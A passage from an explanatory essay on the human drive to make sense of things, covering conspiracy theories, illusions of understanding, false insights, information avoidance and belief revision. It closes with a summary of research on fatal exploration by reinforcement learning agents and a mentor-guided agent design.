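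That is only a correlation, and other causes probably contribute. Chater and Loewenstein cite a finding that conspiracy theories appeal especially to people who have little trust in others and feel economically insecure. Someone officials have often lied to may suspect a plot without an unusually strong wish to make sense of things.

Chater and Loewenstein describe the appeal of these theories in terms of code length. The theory that the US government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 takes a long time to state, because it includes hired hijackers and explosives in the buildings, but it leaves almost nothing unexplained. "God causes everything" is very short but predicts so little that a believer must still remember each event separately.

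In one model, people choose the explanation with the smallest total code length, which should count against complicated plots. Suppose a disaster leaves ten odd facts that each take 12 bits to record as coincidences, 120 in total. A plot that explains them all but takes 150 bits to state is a worse explanation. But someone who already believes in a secret group with the power to arrange disasters doesn't have to encode that part again. If it accounts for 100 of the 150 bits, the plot adds only 50, far fewer than the 120 needed to record the facts as coincidences. Choosing the shortest code therefore protects people from far-fetched theories only as long as their background beliefs are sound.

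### Feeling sure and being right

People often think they understand things better than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes an experiment in which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these things worked, and afterwards rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. In *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) found the illusion again for devices in three studies with 607 participants in total.

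*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may overestimate their understanding of a device because they confuse knowing how to use it with knowing how it works. They may also count what they could easily look up as something they already understand. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that the illusion may grow as search engines and AI make answers easier to get. Someone who already feels that they understand a zip feels no drive to learn how it works, even where that drive might have been useful.

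The pleasure of sudden insight can also accompany a wrong answer. Danek and Wiley (2017), in *What about False Insights*, showed this with 70 people who tried to work out how 37 magic tricks were done. Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, then produced false insights on purpose. They had 150 students study lists of related words, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling", and then solve anagrams. One anagram in each set was designed to suggest a wrong answer related to the list. After the gardening words, for example, students saw the letters of "endanger" arranged to look like "gardener". Students reported an "aha" moment for a wrong answer in 37% of trials with these misleading anagrams, compared with 7% to 9% for the other anagrams.

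In a second experiment with another 150 people, the trap produced false insights in 24% of trials when people had seen the related words and the letters looked like the wrong answer. The rate was between 7% and 12% when only one of these conditions held, or neither. People rated their false insights slightly weaker than their correct ones, at 5.8 against 6.1 out of 10 in the first experiment and 5.4 against 6.1 in the second, so the strength of an insight would give a person little warning that it was false.

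Insights are usually correct outside such traps, so the feeling is still a useful guide. But it can spread to unrelated claims. Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues gave people 26 statements, each containing an anagram they had 20 seconds to solve, as The Psychologist describes. The 300 participants rated statements as more likely to be true if they had solved the anagram, even when the statements were false, according to the abstract in MindBlog's *The dark side of eureka* (2021). The effect was strongest, at about 0.63 standard deviations, when solving the anagram gave them an "aha" moment. That is fairly large for a puzzle that provided no evidence about the statement.

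A clear but wrong explanation can be as satisfying as a correct one. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022), in *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, randomly assigned 149 trainee teachers to watch one of two videos about force. One video was correct, and the other taught the common misconception that a moving object stores force and stops when the force runs out. The researchers made the videos as alike as they could in other respects.

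| | Correct video | Misleading video |
|---|---|---|
| Score for correct ideas, before and after (0 to 1) | 0.45 to 0.63 | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| Score for mistaken ideas, before and after (0 to 1) | 0.33 to 0.35 | 0.34 to 0.65 |
| Belief that they understood (1 is strongest, 5 is weakest) | 1.71 | 1.66 |

Students who watched the misleading video were about as confident as the other group. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer had expected them to be more confident, because the video's mistake fits everyday experience. Even so, a drive that rewards the feeling of understanding would have rewarded both groups equally, though one had watched a misleading explanation. The students knew little physics and had no chance to test what they had learned. A student who tried to predict how a puck slides on ice would have been more likely to notice the mistake.

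### Clarity that ends inquiry

Nguyen (2021) argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* that other people can exploit the feeling of understanding. Nobody has time to investigate every question fully, so people need a quick way to judge when they have thought about something enough. Nguyen hypothesizes that they often rely on the feeling of clarity, continuing to think while they are confused and moving on once an idea feels clear. Anyone who can produce this feeling artificially can therefore get people to stop examining an idea before they find its faults.

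A manipulator can mislead people by imitating the feeling of real understanding. This takes a system of ideas that first makes scattered facts seem to fit together, then lets people explain new events quickly and easily. The manipulator has an advantage over an honest teacher, who has to include the facts that don't fit. Nguyen compares this to the advantage of a restaurant that can make food delicious without worrying about whether it is healthy.

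Nguyen's main example is the political broadcaster Rush Limbaugh, who presented politics as a struggle between good people and an organised enemy. A listener who accepted this could immediately explain any disagreement, even from scientists and journalists, as the enemy's work. Nguyen also quotes a flat-Earth believer who finds that the universe has become "more manageable". Such ideas last longest where mistakes have no obvious result. A false theory of bridge-building leads to collapsed bridges, but someone with a false theory of morality or climate science may never see it fail.

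Nguyen offers this as a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing. If it is right, the comparison with hunger has a weakness, because a feeling of clarity is much less reliable evidence of understanding than a full stomach is of having eaten. The drive is supposed to make people learn more than they otherwise would, but a false sense of understanding can satisfy it and make them learn less.

An agent that took no pleasure in understanding would have no reason to prefer a neat theory to a true one, but overconfidence could still make it stop learning too soon. In the earlier guessing example, state A has a probability of 0.7, so a test that is 90% accurate would raise the agent's chance of being right from 0.7 to 0.9. But if the agent wrongly gives A a probability of 0.95, it will expect to guess A whatever the result, and so value the test at zero.

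### Beliefs that people want to keep

People also want their beliefs to be pleasant, and Wojtowicz and colleagues think this desire is useful. The body can check its own blood sugar, but people have to work out whether others like and respect them. Believing that others do is pleasant, which gives people a reason to behave in ways that make it true. However, they could get the same pleasure by believing it without good reason.

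People can't simply believe what they like. In Chater and Loewenstein's example, a teacher who gets ratings of 2 and 3 out of 10 can't see them as 9s and 10s, but can throw them away without reading them properly. People can also apply different standards to different claims. Wojtowicz and colleagues quote the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, who observed that people ask whether they *can* believe something they like, but whether they *must* believe something they don't.

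Chater and Loewenstein's model predicts that people will sometimes avoid information even if they expect it to help them make sense of things. The reason is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Suppose a scientist has a theory that explains a lot, and thinks a new experiment has a 75% chance of supporting it and a 25% chance of undermining it. Support would add 2 units of sense, and failure would remove 4:

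average change in sense = 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 4 = +0.5

If losses hurt twice as much as gains please, the scientist expects to feel worse:

average feeling about the change = 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 × 4 = −0.5

The scientist also values how much sense things make to them in the end, and on average things make more sense after the experiment. So they will avoid the experiment only if they care more about the change in how much sense things make than about the level they end up with.

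News about how well one's life is going is harder to face. New information usually helps people make sense of things on average, but people with realistic expectations can't expect good news on average, because they would already have taken it into account. Suppose a teacher's ratings are equally likely to be one point better or worse than expected, and a one-point drop feels twice as bad as a one-point rise feels good. The average feeling about the change is then 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5. The teacher will look only if curiosity outweighs dread. A teacher who doesn't look can't improve, so the next ratings may be worse and even harder to face. Chater and Loewenstein expect this to happen most to people who give the present much more weight than the future.

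Research by Chen and Heese supports part of this account. Wojtowicz and colleagues report that it found that people who want to act selfishly without feeling selfish stop looking into the effects of their actions once what they know suggests nobody will be hurt. They compare such people to scientists who stop collecting data as soon as the results support their favoured hypothesis.

That finding shows people protecting a good opinion of themselves, but it doesn't test the model's more distinctive prediction, that people protect neat explanations. Testing that would require information that threatens an explanation without affecting how people see themselves or their prospects. Chater and Loewenstein cite jurors who resist evidence against their first view of a case, even though the verdict won't affect their own lives. But jurors may also dislike admitting a mistake.

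People don't avoid bad news consistently, either. In the painful-heat experiment, people accepted pain to learn the result of a coin toss they couldn't influence. Chater and Loewenstein themselves expect that people will most often go looking for information they strongly suspect will make them miserable.

A teacher who cared only about teaching well would usually read the ratings, since they are free and might help. But Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that anxiety can ruin an exam or a speech, so overconfidence may help someone who would otherwise panic. A purely goal-directed but anxious teacher might therefore sensibly wait until after an important lecture to read the ratings. A calm one might never read them, wrongly assuming that their teaching is fine and that they would learn nothing from the ratings.

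### One interpretation at a time

Wojtowicz and colleagues cite evidence that people consider one explanation at a time, much as they see an ambiguous drawing as either a vase or two faces but never both at once. An ideal reasoner would weigh every possible explanation by its probability, but people look for a better one by making small changes to the one they hold, and they leave most of their other beliefs alone. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared knowledge to a ship that sailors must repair at sea with whatever is on board, because they can never rebuild it in dock.

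This saves a lot of effort, but it can leave a person stuck. Suppose a commuter believes that rain delays the morning train. The train is actually late because it waits for passengers from a ferry, which is delayed by high winds. It is often windy when it rains, so the rain theory works fairly well, and describing the delays with it takes 70 bits, including the exceptions. The ferry theory would take 45. But if the commuter gives up the rain theory before finding the ferry theory, they have to list every delay separately, which takes 100 bits. Learning about the ferry doesn't help unless they also think of the wind. A commuter who accepts only changes that shorten the description will therefore keep the rain theory and add an exception whenever it fails.

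The drive for sense-making can make this better or worse. A growing list of exceptions may annoy the commuter into looking for a better theory. But the rain theory already satisfies most of their wish for an explanation, and if they gave it up, the trains would make less sense to them for a while. Chater and Loewenstein expect loss aversion to make people resist giving up such a theory, especially when they might have to rethink other things too.

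Some resistance to changing one's beliefs is sensible. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that changing a belief takes time and attention, and that changing a basic belief can require changing many others. They suggest that a dogmatic reluctance to reconsider may partly be a way of taking this effort into account. Rethinking one's whole view of the world after every small surprise, such as a late train, would leave little time for anything else.

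This failure comes mainly from limited computation, so an agent without a drive would fail too if it searched in the same way. It would also have trouble seeing that a wider search was worthwhile. The ferry and the wind each seem useless on their own, just as a single test was worth nothing in the earlier two-test example. An agent that evaluated one step at a time would keep the rain theory even with no emotional attachment to it.

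### Are puzzles empty calories?

The drive can also reward people for making sense of things that teach them almost nothing. Chater and Loewenstein compare activities that do this to fast food, which uses salt and fat to appeal to tastes that evolved when both were scarce. Their examples include Sudoku, crosswords and the game *Angry Birds*, which makes players feel they are constantly working things out, though what they learn never builds into anything useful. The noisy television has a similar effect on artificial agents.

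Wojtowicz and colleagues add the example of mystery novels, whose writers build suspense in order to release it. They compare this to a long dinner, where people avoid snacks beforehand so that they will be hungry, then spread the meal over several courses. Readers likewise seek out a gap in their understanding because they expect to enjoy closing it.

Whether this is a loss depends on what one counts as a benefit. The forecasting argument justifies the drive by its later usefulness, and an evening with a detective novel adds little to that. But people can reasonably want understanding for itself, just as people who use birth control can reasonably want sexual pleasure for itself, even though natural selection produced that pleasure because it led to children.

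John Stuart Mill argued that some pleasures are better than others, and that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied". Chater and Loewenstein take this to mean that people do and should seek insight for its own sake. If so, reading history can be time well spent even when it never proves useful.

Mill's argument defends studying history better than it defends solving Sudoku. What someone works out in a Sudoku doesn't help them understand anything beyond that puzzle, so the pleasure is closer to Mill's lower pleasures. Sudoku may still be a good way to relax. It becomes a loss when someone spends so much time on puzzles that they neglect things they care about more, including subjects they would have enjoyed understanding.

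A purely goal-directed agent would almost completely avoid this failure, because it gives up crosswords once they stop serving its other goals. But if Mill is right, it would miss something valuable whenever it put down a book that had stopped being useful.

### When exploring is fatal

Most mistakes about what to learn waste time, but some can't be undone. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out that much research on reinforcement learning assumes an agent can recover from anything it tries. They ask what happens without that assumption.

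To meet a demanding standard called strong asymptotic optimality, an agent must eventually do as well as anyone could from its position, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The standard is easier to meet than it sounds, because an agent that has fallen into an inescapable pit only has to do as well as is possible there.

The theorem also assumes that the agent's real environment contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action that leads to nearly perfect rewards forever. Under these assumptions, Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if the agent keeps meeting recognisable situations in which some fixed plan would cause the event with at least a certain probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent will either destroy itself or lose the ability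 to. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent in the real world that could no longer do anything fatal would have lost many of its ordinary abilities.

The proof has two steps:

1. The agent must try everything again and again. Suppose it has tried some plan ten times and never tries it again. There is a possible environment that looks exactly the same so far, but in which the eleventh attempt leads to perfect rewards forever. An agent that stopped at ten would fall short there, so it wouldn't meet the standard in every environment.
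2. If a plan has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1%, that is 37% after 100 attempts and about 0.004% after 1,000. Over unlimited attempts it falls to zero.

One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether they could fly if they jumped from high enough. It seemed unlikely, but if they never tried, they might miss something wonderful. An agent that meets the standard can't leave that possibility untested, so it has to jump.

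Cohen and colleagues also prove a slightly weaker result for agents that only have to approach the best results on average over time. For these agents, destruction either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

The theorem is a strong argument against requiring an agent to eventually do as well as possible in every environment. It is a much weaker argument against a drive to understand, because the proof doesn't involve a reward for learning and applies equally to Thompson sampling, which has no such reward. A person's curiosity doesn't guarantee that they will eventually reach that level of performance. It competes with fear, which can stop someone who wonders what falling off a cliff is like from trying it.

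An agent that maximises its expected reward can avoid this fate by giving up. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, an agent can choose a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5, or a risky one that gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 at every step from then on. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the risky action will never give a reward, and a 25% chance that it does so from the start. It weights each step's reward 90% as much as the previous step's. On a scale where a constant reward of 1 is worth 1, trying the risky action once at the start is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, which is better than the 0.5 from always choosing the safe action. But if the agent tries the risky action at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. One more attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so it stops trying.

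The agent may be wrong to stop, since there is still about a 1% chance that the risky action would have given rewards forever from some later time. It takes this risk by not trying everything. Its safety also depends on its beliefs about danger. Even without curiosity, an agent that thinks a cliff is probably low may jump because it expects to gain by jumping, and die.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a trained pilot if the task is flying. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn a lot, and it learns from what happens. They prove that in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and stops needing help, as long as it doesn't give too much weight to rewards in the distant future. In a simple simulated world with permanent dangers, it outperformed both its mentor and earlier agents that explored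 for themselves.

Mentee still uses expected information gain to decide when to explore, so it keeps something like curiosity but lets a mentor choose the experiments. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert or recognise every danger, because some fatal sequences of actions are too complicated and unfamiliar for the mentor ever to try. But a reckless mentor could still get the agent killed.
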